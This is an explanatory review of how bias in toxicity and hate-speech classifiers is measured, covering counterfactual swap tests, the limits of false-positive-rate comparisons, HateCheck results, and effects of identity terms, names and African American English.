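Instead of comparing groups of texts, a researcher can compare two versions of one text. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, replaced each identity term in a comment with others from a list and averaged the changes in score. If *f(x)* is the score of the original text and *x′* is a version with a different term, the gap is:

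Counterfactual token fairness gap = average over all *x′* of |*f(x)* − *f(x′)*|

Their uncorrected model gave "Some people are gay" a toxicity score of 0.98. The score fell to 0.02 when "gay" was replaced with "straight", 0.04 with "Christian", 0.28 with "Jewish" and 0.46 with "Muslim". The average change across these four swaps is 0.78. This calculation needs no threshold or toxicity label, and it works on real comments as well as templates.

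Bias can look mild when averaged over many texts. On harmless forum comments of at most ten words, the same model's average gap was 0.14, although swapping "gay" for "straight" could change a score by 0.96. *When to Invoke* (2026) raises the same objection to fairness research in general, where studies often report an average bias but omit the variance between groups, which can hide a severe problem for one group.

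Scores can be wrong even when the gap is zero. Garg and colleagues trained a model that replaced the listed identity terms with a single placeholder, which made its gap zero by design. It scored "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" at 0.61 each, so both harmless sentences would be above a threshold of 0.5.

The test can also give a different result from group error rates. Suppose "Muslim" occurs only in comments about politics and "deaf" only in comments about health care. A classifier could label all of these comments correctly, and so have equal error rates for the two terms, but fail when "Muslim" appears in a comment about health care. Whether that matters depends on how likely people are to write such comments.

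The method's weakness is that it assumes both versions should get the same score. "That's so gay" is a common insult, while "That's so straight" is not. Replacing "black" with "white" in a harmless comment about "black power" may well make it toxic. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric, and a good classifier should score their two versions differently.

The researchers suspected asymmetric pairs were more common among toxic comments. A comment that is toxic only because it invokes a stereotype about one group usually becomes harmless when it names another, so they focused on the gap for harmless comments. This excludes many asymmetric pairs but not the "black power" kind. Asymmetric pairs are fairly common. When the researchers trained a model to give nearly equal scores to all swapped versions, it missed 83 toxic comments with identity terms that the uncorrected model had caught.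 One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 had an asymmetric counterpart.

Some swaps also produce nonsense. Turning "Christians go to church" into a natural sentence about Jews requires changing "church" to "synagogue" as well as "Christians" to "Jews". According to *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (2022), researchers had tested swapping methods mainly on short texts or texts with a single identity term.

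### Why a gap in false positive rates is not proof

A classifier can have a higher FPR on texts about one group because more of those texts are toxic, so a higher FPR alone isn't clear evidence of a spurious cue. Suppose 28% of 1,000 texts about a group are toxic, compared with 8% of 1,000 other texts. In both sets, the classifier finds 70% of the toxic texts (recall) and 80% of its flags are correct (precision). It then wrongly flags 49 of the 720 non-toxic texts about the group, an FPR of 6.8%, and 14 of the 920 other non-toxic texts, an FPR of 1.5%.

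| | Texts about the group | Other texts |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 280 | 80 |
| Toxic and flagged | 196 | 56 |
| All flagged texts | 245 | 70 |
| Harmless but flagged | 49 | 14 |
| Harmless | 720 | 920 |
| False positive rate | 6.8% | 1.5% |

The FPR is about four and a half times as high for texts about the group, even though a flag is equally reliable in both sets. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general relation, where *p* is the share of toxic texts:

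FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − precision)/precision × recall

If precision and recall are equal in two groups but *p* is not, their false positive rates must differ. Chouldechova showed this for COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether criminal defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk. But a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups, and 51% of the Black defendants in the data had reoffended, compared with 39% of the white defendants. Some difference in error rates was therefore unavoidable.

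Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, without any threshold. They considered three conditions. The first is that scores are calibrated in each group, so that, for example, 30% of each group's texts with a score of 0.3 are toxic. The second is that harmless texts have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that toxic texts do too. All three can hold only if the same proportion of texts is toxic in both groups or the classifier predicts perfectly.

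A few lines of algebra show why. Let *a* be the average score of harmless texts and *b* that of toxic ones. Calibration makes the average score of a whole group equal to its toxic share, *p*, so (1 − *p*)*a* + *pb* = *p*, which rearranges to *a*/(1 − *b*) = *p*/(1 − *p*). The left side must be the same for both groups, but the right side is 0.39 when 28% of the texts are toxic and 0.09 when 8% are. With these different shares, all three conditions can hold only if *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that the three conditions can hold approximately only when one of the two exceptions approximately holds. They do not recommend which condition to give up.

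The FPR can also change without any change to the classifier. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) points out that it depends on how a group's risk is distributed. If we add 1,000 plainly harmless texts about the group to the example and the classifier flags none of them, the FPR falls from 6.8% to 2.8%, even though the classifier still wrongly flags the same 49 texts.

According to *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), unequal false positive rates can indicate miscalibrated scores, different base rates (here, shares of toxic texts), or both. Templates help separate these explanations for abuse classifiers because half of the sentences for every term are toxic, so different base rates cannot cause a gap. A swap test also shows directly whether the word changes the score.

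Different base rates do not rule out bias, though, because a well-calibrated model can still rely on a spurious cue. The people affected may also care little about the statistical explanation. *Fairness in machine learning* argues against equal false positive rates as a test of fairness, but accepts that errors can do more harm when they are concentrated in one community.

### Finding cues that nobody listed

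All these measures require someone to name a group or a word in advance. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search. A language model reads samples of the training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for a text. The method then uses statistical tests to keep the patterns that predict a label in each of two separate parts of the data.

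The remaining steps check whether the trained classifier uses the pattern. The program first tests whether the classifier is unusually likely to choose the wrong label when the pattern points to it. A language model then rewrites texts to remove the pattern while keeping their meaning, a second model checks the rewrites, and the program measures how far the classifier's probability for the label falls. These checks are necessary because a correlation in the data may not affect the classifier. In another task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, one pattern multiplied the odds of a label by ten, but neither of the two classifiers tested relied on it.

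The search produced ten patterns when run on a version of the forum comments that Borkan and colleagues had released. Six contained identity words, and together they covered six of the eight groups labeled in the data. The search missed "male" and "female", perhaps because comments about men and women are toxic only about half as often as comments about gay people. A simpler method, which ranks single words by how strongly they are associated with toxicity, found none of the eight groups because its top ten words were all insults.

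The ten patterns also included derogatory language, which is legitimate evidence of toxicity, so a person still has to decide which of the cues the program finds are spurious. The program cannot find cues that don't fit a true-or-false rule. Ravuru and Srivastava give topic and style as examples, which suggests that it would miss much of the effect of dialect. In a check of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 kept the correct label. When patterns occur together, the program removes them together, so the measured effect is an upper limit for any one of them.

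### Missing and unrepeatable measurements

Of 56 peer-reviewed studies of hate speech detection from 2017 to 2025, only 20 (35.7%) fully reported an analysis of fairness or bias. Studies published after 2022 were about twice as likely to do so as earlier ones. Both findings come from a systematic review by Aqsa Iftikhar and Ramesh Kumar Ayyasamy, summarised in *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (Vergani, 2026).

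Even a careful measurement can go out of date. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without documenting it, which changed individual scores. Hartmann and colleagues report that the ranking of 37 language models by toxicity also changed when researchers rescored a benchmark with a later Perspective model. Perspective also read only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its published documentation. An identity term after that point could not affect the score, so a test on such comments would have found no bias from the term.

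Undocumented updates may cause the same problem with other services. Hartmann and colleagues note that OpenAI's moderation service uses a single "latest" label, even though the model behind it can change. They recommend using open models with clear version numbers and recording the date and threshold for every stored Perspective score.

Their archive of Perspective scores contains record identifiers but no texts, so researchers have to find the original datasets, and some posts may have disappeared. Where the texts survive and are labeled for toxicity and group, anyone can still calculate error rates at a new threshold, or a BPSN AUC. A new swap test will be impossible once Perspective has closed, because it needs scores for sentences that Perspective has not already scored.

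## How much do group words, gendered words and personal names raise the score?

The first version of Perspective's toxicity model often scored harmless sentences containing the word "gay" higher than insults aimed at other groups. Most other group words had a smaller effect, and a few lowered the score. In 2019 Borkan and colleagues compared that version with the sixth, using Dixon and colleagues' 77,000 template sentences. Jigsaw had trained the sixth version on extra harmless comments that contained some of the affected words.

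### Group words in identical sentences

A low BPSN AUC means harmless sentences with the term often score higher than toxic sentences about other groups, and a high negative AEG means they score higher than other harmless sentences.

| Term | BPSN AUC, version 1 | BPSN AUC, version 6 | Negative AEG, version 1 | Negative AEG, version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
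| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| transgender | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| heterosexual | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| bisexual | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| queer | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| black | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| african american | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.05 | 0.16 |
| straight | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.26 | −0.17 |

For "gay", the first version scored the harmless sentence above the toxic one in 43% of pairs, and the sixth version did so in 16%. But a harmless sentence with "gay" outscored a harmless sentence about another group in 98% of pairs in the first version (a negative AEG of 0.48) and still did so in 97% in the sixth.

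These results are compatible. As an invented example, suppose the scores of harmless sentences with "gay" drop from 0.8 to 0.4, while other harmless sentences stay at 0.1 and toxic ones at 0.7. A site with a high threshold would then flag far fewer of the sentences with "gay", but a site with a low threshold would still flag them and no other harmless sentences.

The table also shows that the effect depends more on the word than on the group it names. "Heterosexual" and "straight" name the same people, yet the first version scored harmless sentences with "heterosexual" unusually high and those with "straight" unusually low. "Black" also raised scores, but "African American" did not. A developer who tests only one word per group can therefore miss the bias or overestimate it.

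### Real comments about the same groups

Borkan and colleagues found a larger bias in real forum comments, which they split by length. In comments of fewer than 100 characters about gay and lesbian people, the first version's scores for toxic and harmless comments overlapped almost completely, so it could barely tell abuse from ordinary talk. This second fault did not show up in the template test, where the same model separated toxic from harmless sentences with "gay" almost perfectly (an AUC of 0.98).

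The sixth version did better on short comments for most groups. It improved much less on comments of all lengths, probably because most of the training examples Jigsaw had added were short comments, where the skew was greatest. It did not improve for groups for which Jigsaw had added no harmless examples, such as Black and Asian people. The comparison has no separate figure for long comments, only figures for short comments and for all comments together.

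The groups with the most bias towards toxicity were Black people, gay and lesbian people and Jews, all frequent targets of abuse online. Men, Christians and Asian people had the least. The raters' labels show how unevenly toxicity is spread in this collection:

| Comments that refer to | Number | Share that raters judged toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Gay and lesbian people | 10,997 | 28.4% |
| Heterosexual people | 1,291 | 22.8% |
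| Transgender people | 2,499 | 21.3% |
| Men | 44,484 | 15.0% |
| Women | 53,429 | 13.7% |
| All comments | 1,804,875 | 8.0% |

Comments about heterosexual people are toxic almost three times as often as comments overall, perhaps because people mostly mention heterosexuality when they argue about homosexuality. That would fit the raised scores for "heterosexual". The shares may differ in a random sample, because Jigsaw used earlier models to choose some comments that were likely to mention a group.

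### HateCheck

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck*, a test with harder sentences than the deliberately simple templates Dixon and colleagues wrote. They reviewed earlier research, interviewed 21 people at 16 British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate, and then wrote 29 small tests, each for one thing a hate speech classifier should get right. Eighteen of these contain hateful sentences, and the other eleven contain harmless ones that resemble hate, such as "I love immigrants", which differs from its hateful counterpart by one word.

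Most sentences come from templates that name one of seven groups. Five trained annotators labelled each sentence, and if fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the team dropped the sentence and all others from its template. That left 3,728 sentences, typically about nine words long.

Röttger and colleagues tested four classifiers. They made two by further training BERT, a pretrained language model, on hate speech datasets of 24,783 and 99,996 tweets. The third was Perspective's "identity attack" score with a threshold of 0.5, as of December 2020. The fourth was SiftNinja, a commercial service, as of January 2021. The table gives the percentage of sentences that each classifier flagged as hateful.

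| Sentences | Number | BERT, smaller set | BERT, larger set | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral mention of a group ("I live with two …") | 126 | 79.4 | 41.3 | 15.9 | 0.0 |
| Praise for a group ("… are great") | 189 | 78.3 | 47.1 | 46.0 | 0.0 |
| Negated hate ("No … deserves to die") | 133 | 87.2 | 88.0 | 96.2 | 3.8 |
| Criticism that quotes hate | 173 | 73.4 | 67.1 | 84.4 | 20.2 |
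| Reclaimed slurs | 81 | 60.5 | 66.7 | 71.6 | 81.5 |
| Harmless profanity | 100 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| All harmless sentences | 1,165 | 64.0 | 51.5 | 51.8 | 13.4 |
| All hateful sentences | 2,563 | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |

SiftNinja's zeros mean little, because it flagged only 9% of the hateful sentences. The BERT model trained on the smaller dataset flagged nearly four in five neutral mentions of a group, slightly more than its rate for hateful sentences. Perspective flagged 16% of neutral mentions but almost half of the compliments, so the group word alone doesn't explain its errors. It did worst when a hateful phrase appeared next to the group word, even if the rest of the sentence rejected the hate. None of the four had trouble with harmless swearing, perhaps because swearing is common in ordinary tweets, so the training data contain many harmless examples.

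For each group, 421 sentences come from exactly the same templates. These are the error rates on them, in percent:

| Group | BERT, smaller set | BERT, larger set | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 65.1 | 47.7 | 19.5 | 77.0 |
| Trans people | 30.9 | 30.6 | 19.2 | 73.6 |
| Gay people | 26.1 | 25.7 | 19.2 | 74.1 |
| Black people | 30.2 | 27.8 | 19.5 | 73.4 |
| Disabled people | 29.0 | 62.9 | 20.2 | 77.0 |
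| Muslims | 27.8 | 26.4 | 20.4 | 72.4 |
| Immigrants | 29.5 | 41.1 | 19.5 | 74.1 |

These error rates combine wrongful flags with missed hate. Of the 421 sentences, 325 are hateful and 96 are harmless. The smaller-set BERT made 274 errors on the sentences about women, so it missed at least 178 hateful ones, even if it wrongly flagged all 96 harmless ones. Most of its errors on these sentences were therefore failures to catch hate against women. Perspective's error rates are nearly equal across the groups, but that doesn't show that it classified the sentences well.

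The 81 sentences with reclaimed slurs cover five slurs, with few sentences for each, so a classifier's average depends heavily on which slurs the test contains. The smaller-set BERT correctly passed 17 of the 19 sentences with the n-word and all 15 with "b*tch", but none of the 47 with "queer" or either of two anti-gay slurs. The larger-set BERT and Perspective both flagged every reclaimed use of the n-word. Judging by its figures, Perspective passed 12 of the 15 sentences with "queer".

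Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, found that a small guard model released in 2025 still flagged 52% of the reclaimed slurs in HateCheck. Two of the three work for a company that sells online safety software. All these figures are for English. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which extended the test to ten languages, left out reclaimed slurs because most of the languages have no direct equivalents.

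### Disability: large in short sentences, small in longer ones

*Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities* (Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2020) reports that Perspective gave "I am a person" a toxicity score of 0.08 and "I am a tall person" 0.03. The score was 0.39 for "I am a blind person", 0.44 for "I am a deaf person" and 0.62 for "I am a person with mental illness". Adding "with mental illnesses" to "I will fight for people" raised the score from 0.14 to 0.54.

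They then ran a broader test and found a much smaller effect. They took 1,000 sentences from Reddit that contained "he" or "she", replaced the pronoun with each of 56 phrases for disabled people, and measured the change in the score. Phrases that US disability and anti-discrimination guidelines recommend, such as "a person with depression", raised the score by 0.007 on average. A rise of 0.007 takes a comment over a threshold of 0.8 only if it already scored above 0.793. Phrases that the guidelines advise against raised the score by 0.057. Some of these, such as "an insane person", are often insults, so part of that rise may be correct.

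The results of the two tests probably differ in part because a Reddit sentence contains other words that influence the score, while "I am a deaf person" contains little besides the disability term. The average also combines increases with decreases and covers types of disability with quite different effects, so some phrases may still raise the score.

Hutchinson and colleagues looked for a cause in Jigsaw's forum comments. Of the 4,889 comments that mentioned mental illness, 21% were toxic. The researchers compared these comments with an equal number that did not mention mental illness, balancing toxic and harmless comments in both groups. Words about homelessness, guns and drugs were much more common in the comments about mental illness. A model may therefore associate mental illness with grim subjects as well as with insults. *Automated Ableism* (2023), a later study of sentiment and toxicity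 models, found that every model it tested was highly sensitive to words for disability, so the effect was not limited to Perspective.

### Gendered words

Words for women had little effect on Perspective's scores for template sentences. In its sixth version, a harmless sentence with "female" scored lower than a harmless sentence about another group in 63% of pairs, compared with 75% for "male". So both words scored below average, with "female" a little higher than "male".

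Very short sentences again gave larger differences. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) reports that Perspective gave "I am a woman" twice the toxicity score of "I am a man". But it scored "I am a gay woman" only 9 points higher than "I am a gay man", so the effects of two words can't simply be added together.

A more recent comparison, in *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), found a small difference in the same direction. In HONEST, a set of unfinished sentences for testing language models, "The mother is a …" had an insult score of 0.081 and "The father is a …" had 0.062. The survey treats such differences as a sign of entrenched stereotypes, but no ordinary threshold would flag one sentence and not the other. The survey also compares "The woman is the best …" (a toxicity score of 0.061) with "The husband is meant to be …" (0.037), but these sentences differ in more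 than gender.

Park and colleagues found much larger effects in models they trained on about 18,000 tweets, which were collected largely through keyword searches. A third of the tweets were labelled sexist. They tested the models on 576 pairs of template sentences that differed only in gender, such as "You are a good woman" and "You are a good man". One network had a false positive equality difference of 0.263. For two groups of equal size, this measure is the gap between their false positive rates, so the network wrongly flagged harmless sentences with female words about 26 percentage points more often than their male counterparts.

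The same network had a gap of 2 points (0.021) after training on about 60,000 tweets that another team had sampled more systematically. Across nine combinations of network and word vectors, the gap ranged from 14 to 37 points after training on the sexist tweets and from 0.1 to 4.5 points after training on the larger set. The bias was always against female words.

The two datasets differ in their labels as well as their sampling. One labels sexism and the other labels abuse of any kind, while the test sentences count as abusive if they contain an insult, whatever its target. A sexism detector that passes "I hate men" may therefore be correct by the definition it was trained on. This could explain part of the gap in missed abuse, which was 31 points for the network trained on sexist tweets. It does not explain the wrongful flags, because "You are a good woman" is neither sexist nor abusive.

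In *Unintended Bias in Misogyny Detection*, Nozza, Volpetti and Fersini (2019) trained a detector specifically for misogyny on 4,000 tweets, 45% of them misogynous. Its AUC was 0.717 on ordinary tweets but 0.634 on 1,464 short test sentences that placed twelve words for women in the same contexts, such as "appreciate …" and "hit …".

Their false positive equality difference was 17.49, compared with Park's 0.263, but it presumably adds up ten training runs, as Dixon and colleagues' figure does. If so, the average difference per word was about 15 percentage points, almost the same as in the Wikipedia model. All twelve words refer to women, so the result shows that the detector treated synonyms differently, but not how it would have treated words for men.

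In HateCheck, the BERT model trained on the larger dataset had an error rate of 48% for women and 26% for gay people, although that dataset was the same Twitter collection on which Park and colleagues found small gender gaps. Park and colleagues counted both "abusive" and "hateful" tweets as positive examples, while Röttger and colleagues counted only the "hateful" ones. Any insults to women that annotators had labelled "abusive" would therefore have trained the HateCheck model to treat such language as not hateful. Neither team tested this explanation, but if it is right, the same tweets can produce a gender bias under one label definition and almost none under another.

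The failure to detect hatred of women persists in some newer models. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, ran HateCheck on four large language models from Chinese companies in September 2026. One model missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than otherwise identical sentences about other groups, and another missed them 4.4 points more often. The first model labelled "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike but labelled the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. Differences in wrongful flags largely disappeared when only the group named varied, so gendered words in these models mainly affect how much hate goes undetected.

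### Names of famous people

*Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019) tested whether a toxicity model's score depends on the name in a sentence. The model gave "I hate Justin Timberlake" a score of 0.90, "I hate Katy Perry" 0.80, "I hate Taylor Swift" 0.74 and "I hate Rihanna" 0.69, although all four sentences are equally hostile.

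For a larger test they took 1,000 comments from each of four sources: Facebook pages of politicians, Facebook pages of other public figures, Reddit and a fitness forum. Each comment had at most 50 words and contained a pronoun such as "he" or "she". They replaced the pronoun with the names of controversial people, chosen by how often Wikipedia editors changed the articles about them. On average, a comment's highest and lowest scores were 0.10 to 0.12 apart, depending on the source. Some names raised the scores of Reddit comments by more than 0.03 on average, while others lowered them by almost 0.02. Politicians and actors tended to have higher scores than musicians and athletes.

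Such shifts can still change many decisions. Prabhakaran and colleagues compared the comments that the model labelled toxic before and after each swap. They used the Jaccard distance, which is the share of comments flagged in only one version among all those flagged in either. It was between 0.10 and 0.40, depending on the threshold. They conclude that a swap could flip roughly 10–40% of toxic labels, but this overstates how many comments lose the label. If the model flags 100 comments before the swap and 100 after it, a distance of 0.40 means that 25 comments lose the label and 25 others gain it. At 0.10, about five lose it and about five others gain it.

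The size of these effects probably depends on whose names were chosen. The researchers wanted controversial names because a model was likely to have learned associations with them. They acknowledge that a name can also change a comment's meaning, since comparing someone to Hitler is not the same as comparing him to Gandhi. The test shows that a toxicity model can react to a celebrity's reputation, but it doesn't show whether a model reacts to a private person's name that merely suggests a gender, religion or ethnic group.

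### Names that signal a group

There is much less evidence about ordinary names. In *A Study of Nationality Bias in Names and Perplexity*, Barriere and Cifuentes (2024) collected 8,891 English tweets and, in those that mentioned a person, replaced each name with common names from various countries, making 50 versions per country. They ran the versions through widely used open classifiers and counted how many each classifier flagged, compared with the original tweets.

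| Country of the new names | Change in tweets flagged as hate | Change in tweets flagged as offensive |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | +23.5% | +4.8% |
| United States | +22.0% | +6.1% |
| Germany | +19.0% | +3.3% |
| India | +10.0% | −1.6% |
| Turkey | +7.5% | −0.3% |
| Morocco | +2.0% | −4.9% |

Surprisingly, English names led to more hate flags than Moroccan or Turkish ones, although Moroccan names led a separate emotion classifier to label 60% more tweets as angry. Nobody had labelled the tweets for hate, so the extra flags for English names could be mistakes, or the hate classifier could be missing the same hostility when the target has a Moroccan name.

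The hate figures are also uncertain, because they may rest on very few tweets. They are relative changes, and the corresponding fall in tweets labelled harmless was at most 0.2%, which implies that the classifier had originally flagged only about one tweet in a hundred. All the reported changes in hate flags are multiples of half a percentage point, a pattern that four original tweets with 50 versions each would produce. The figures for offensive language do not have this pattern, but they are much smaller.

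Barriere and Cifuentes kept each name's gender the same, so they did not compare men's names with women's. They also did not compare names within a country, such as those typical of Black and white Americans. Two training sets link certain names with abuse (Arabic first names in Facebook posts, "Kat" in tweets). These links show how a classifier could learn to penalise a name, but not how much an ordinary name raises the score. Little is known about how common the problem is in practice.

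### Which effects are large?

Words for gay people in short texts have the largest well-measured effect on toxicity scores. In Perspective's first version, they made many harmless sentences score higher than insults. The later version reduced this effect but did not remove it. Reclaimed slurs also cause large errors, and all four classifiers tested with HateCheck flagged most of them. Words for disability have a large effect in sentences of four to eight words but a small one in ordinary Reddit sentences.

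Text length seems to account for much of this variation. Prabhakaran and colleagues also found that a name changed the score more when the original sentence scored low (a correlation of −0.48). A harmless sentence has few other signs of toxicity, so a single misleading word can raise its score more. Statements about oneself, such as "I am a deaf person", are often both short and harmless, so they are especially vulnerable to inflated scores.

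Celebrities' names and recommended phrases for disability change the score by a few hundredths of a point or less on average, which matters mainly for comments that already score close to a threshold. The effect of gendered words has no typical size. The gap in wrongful flags ranged from almost nothing to 37 percentage points depending on the training data, and in several hate speech classifiers, missed hatred of women was a larger problem than wrongful flags.

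## How much more often is African American English flagged?

Classifiers trained on labelled tweets flag African American English (AAE) roughly twice as often as the English typical of white Americans. It is harder to say how many of the extra flags are mistakes, because nobody has checked whether the tweets in the largest comparisons are abusive. The comparisons also use a program to estimate each tweet's dialect from its words.

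### How the dialect detector works

In *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016) built the dialect detector that most of this research uses. They collected tweets sent from the United States in 2013 with a location attached. They matched each location to a census block group, an area of about 600 to 3,000 residents, and looked up the percentages of residents who were Black, white, Hispanic and Asian. After removing retweets, promotional messages and accounts with 1,000 or more followers, they had 59.2 million tweets by 2.8 million users. They then averaged the racial and ethnic percentages over all the places each user had tweeted from.

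The neighbourhood is only a starting point, since neighbours do not all write alike. The model also learns four vocabularies, one for each census category. It assigns every word of every tweet to one of them and revises the assignments a few hundred times. In each revision, the probability that a word belongs to vocabulary *k* is proportional to the product of two fractions (leaving out a small correction for rare words):

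P(*k*) ∝ [N_wk ÷ N_k] × [(N_mk + 10π_k) ÷ (N_m + 10)]

The first fraction is the word's share of vocabulary *k*, where N_wk is the number of times the word occurs in that vocabulary and N_k is the total number of words in it. In the second fraction, N_m is the number of other words in the tweet, N_mk is how many of them are currently in vocabulary *k*, and π_k is the neighbourhood percentage. The neighbourhood has the same weight as ten extra words. For example, if a user tweets from places that are 60% Black, and 2 of a tweet's 10 other words are in the Black-aligned vocabulary, the second fraction is (2 + 6) ÷ (10 + 10), or 40%. If most words in a tweet are typical of white areas, the model can count it as white-aligned even when its author lives in a mostly Black area.

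The vocabularies match what linguists know about AAE. "Iont" (for "I don't") is 931 times as likely in the Black-aligned vocabulary as in the other three. Of 31 such spellings from earlier research on AAE pronunciation, 30 are at least as likely there as elsewhere. Habitual "be", as in "I be tripping", was 12 times as frequent in tweets by users with mostly Black-aligned language as in those by users with mostly white-aligned language.

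However, the detector cannot show an author's race. Blodgett and colleagues call the census percentages only a "rough proxy", and many African Americans seldom or never write in AAE. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) compared the detector's estimates with the race that Twitter users had reported in a survey, and found a correlation of 0.21 between a tweet's AAE estimate and having an African American author. The detector also treats a tweet as separate words, so it cannot recognise a construction such as "she be singing" by its grammar. Its vocabulary dates from 2013, and slang changes quickly.

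### Errors on labelled tweets

Sap and colleagues applied the detector to the two Twitter datasets that the HateCheck team later used to train its BERT models. Researchers collected the smaller one by searching for tweets with words from Hatebase, an online list of hate speech terms, and annotators labelled 77% of these tweets "offensive" and 6% "hate speech". In the larger one, the Founta dataset, annotators labelled 27% of the tweets "abusive" and 5% "hateful".

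The more a tweet resembled AAE, the more likely annotators were to label it offensive (a correlation of 0.42 in the Hatebase dataset) or abusive (0.35 in the Founta dataset). To check whether a single word was responsible, the team recalculated the correlations repeatedly, leaving out all tweets with a particular word each time. Almost all the correlations persisted. The exception was a weaker correlation between AAE and the "hateful" label in the Founta dataset, which fell from 0.14 to 0.05 when the team left out tweets containing the n-word spelled with "-a".

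The team then trained a neural network on each dataset and counted its errors on tweets left out of training. Each figure below is the share of tweets without a given label that the classifier mislabeled as having it.

| Dataset and wrong label | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Hatebase: offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Hatebase: hate speech | 0.8% | 3.8% |
| Hatebase: none | 1.1% | 7.9% |
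| Founta: abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Founta: hateful | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Founta: none | 4.2% | 30.5% |

The classifiers wrongly labelled AAE tweets offensive or abusive five to six times as often as white-aligned ones. They also missed abuse more often in white-aligned tweets. The Hatebase classifier labelled 7.9% of offensive or hateful white-aligned tweets "none", compared with 1.1% of offensive or hateful AAE tweets. However, it wrongly applied the "hate speech" label more often to white-aligned tweets.

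The 46.3% false positive rate probably includes some hateful tweets that the classifier gave the milder "offensive" label, because its denominator is all AAE tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, including those they had labelled hate speech. The rate is also based on at most about 300 tweets. The whole test set had about 3,700 tweets, and annotators had labelled about 92% of the AAE tweets offensive. The three false positive rates and the classifier's accuracy on AAE tweets (94.3%) together imply that 92% share, since each error counts as a false positive for exactly one label.

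Because 92% of AAE tweets are labelled offensive, the dialect becomes a cue for offensiveness, just as "gay" became a cue for toxicity in the Wikipedia comments. Some of the tweets' labels may be wrong, since annotators labelled fewer AAE tweets offensive when Sap and colleagues drew their attention to the dialect.

### More flags or more mistakes?

The team also ran the classifiers on two other collections of tweets without abuse labels. One has 56 million tweets with dialect estimates, and the other has 5.4 million tweets by 4,132 survey participants, including 3,184 white and 374 African American people. The table gives the average probability, in percent, that the classifier assigned to each label.

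| Classifier and label | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets | Ratio | African American authors | White authors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatebase: offensive | 38.7 | 18.5 | 2.1 | 20.0 | 13.5 | 1.5 |
| Founta: abusive | 24.6 | 11.4 | 2.2 | 10.8 | 7.4 | 1.5 |

The ratio is smaller for self-reported race, probably because many tweets by African Americans contain little or no AAE.

The often-repeated figure that classifiers flag AAE up to twice as often comes from these unlabelled tweets, so it measures how often classifiers flag each group, not how often they do so wrongly. Sabadin and colleagues, for example, still cited it in 2026 as evidence of over-flagging, but it supports that conclusion only if the two groups of tweets are equally abusive. Sap and colleagues state this assumption in a footnote.

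The ratio of flag rates can differ widely from the ratio of false positive rates. Suppose a classifier flags 60 of 1,000 AAE tweets and 30 of 1,000 white-aligned ones, a ratio of 2, and catches all the abuse. If each group contains 20 abusive tweets, the classifier wrongly flags 40 AAE tweets and 10 white-aligned ones, so the false positive rate is four times as high for AAE. If the AAE group contains 40 abusive tweets and the white-aligned group contains 10, the classifier wrongly flags 20 tweets in each group, and the false positive rates are almost equal.

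A third classifier, which Sap and colleagues trained on Waseem and Hovy's data, showed a similar pattern. On labelled tweets, it wrongly detected sexism in 2.8% of AAE tweets and 2.7% of white-aligned ones. On the 56 million unlabelled tweets, the average probability of sexism it assigned was 17.5% for AAE and 8.2% for white-aligned English. Waseem and Hovy's tweets come from so few people that neither result is reliable, but the results show that a classifier can flag one dialect much more often than another even when its measured error rates for the two are almost equal.

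Correlations can also make a considerable gap in flag rates look negligible. Toxicity scores that the team obtained from Perspective in December 2018 had a correlation of 0.45 with AAE in the Founta dataset, but only 0.06 in the tweets with dialect estimates and 0.04 with African American authorship in the survey tweets. But if African Americans wrote about 9% of the survey tweets, flag rates of 20% for them and 13.5% for everyone else would produce a correlation of only about 0.05.

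### Five datasets and two keywords

In the same year, Davidson and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each of five Twitter datasets, using words and short word sequences as features. They then ran the classifiers on 1.1 million tweets by users whose language was mostly Black-aligned and 14.5 million by users whose language was mostly white-aligned.

| Training dataset and label | Black-aligned tweets | White-aligned tweets | Ratio |
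|---|---|---|---|
| Hatebase: offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Hatebase: hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Founta: abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |
| Founta: hateful | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
| Waseem: sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Waseem and Hovy: sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
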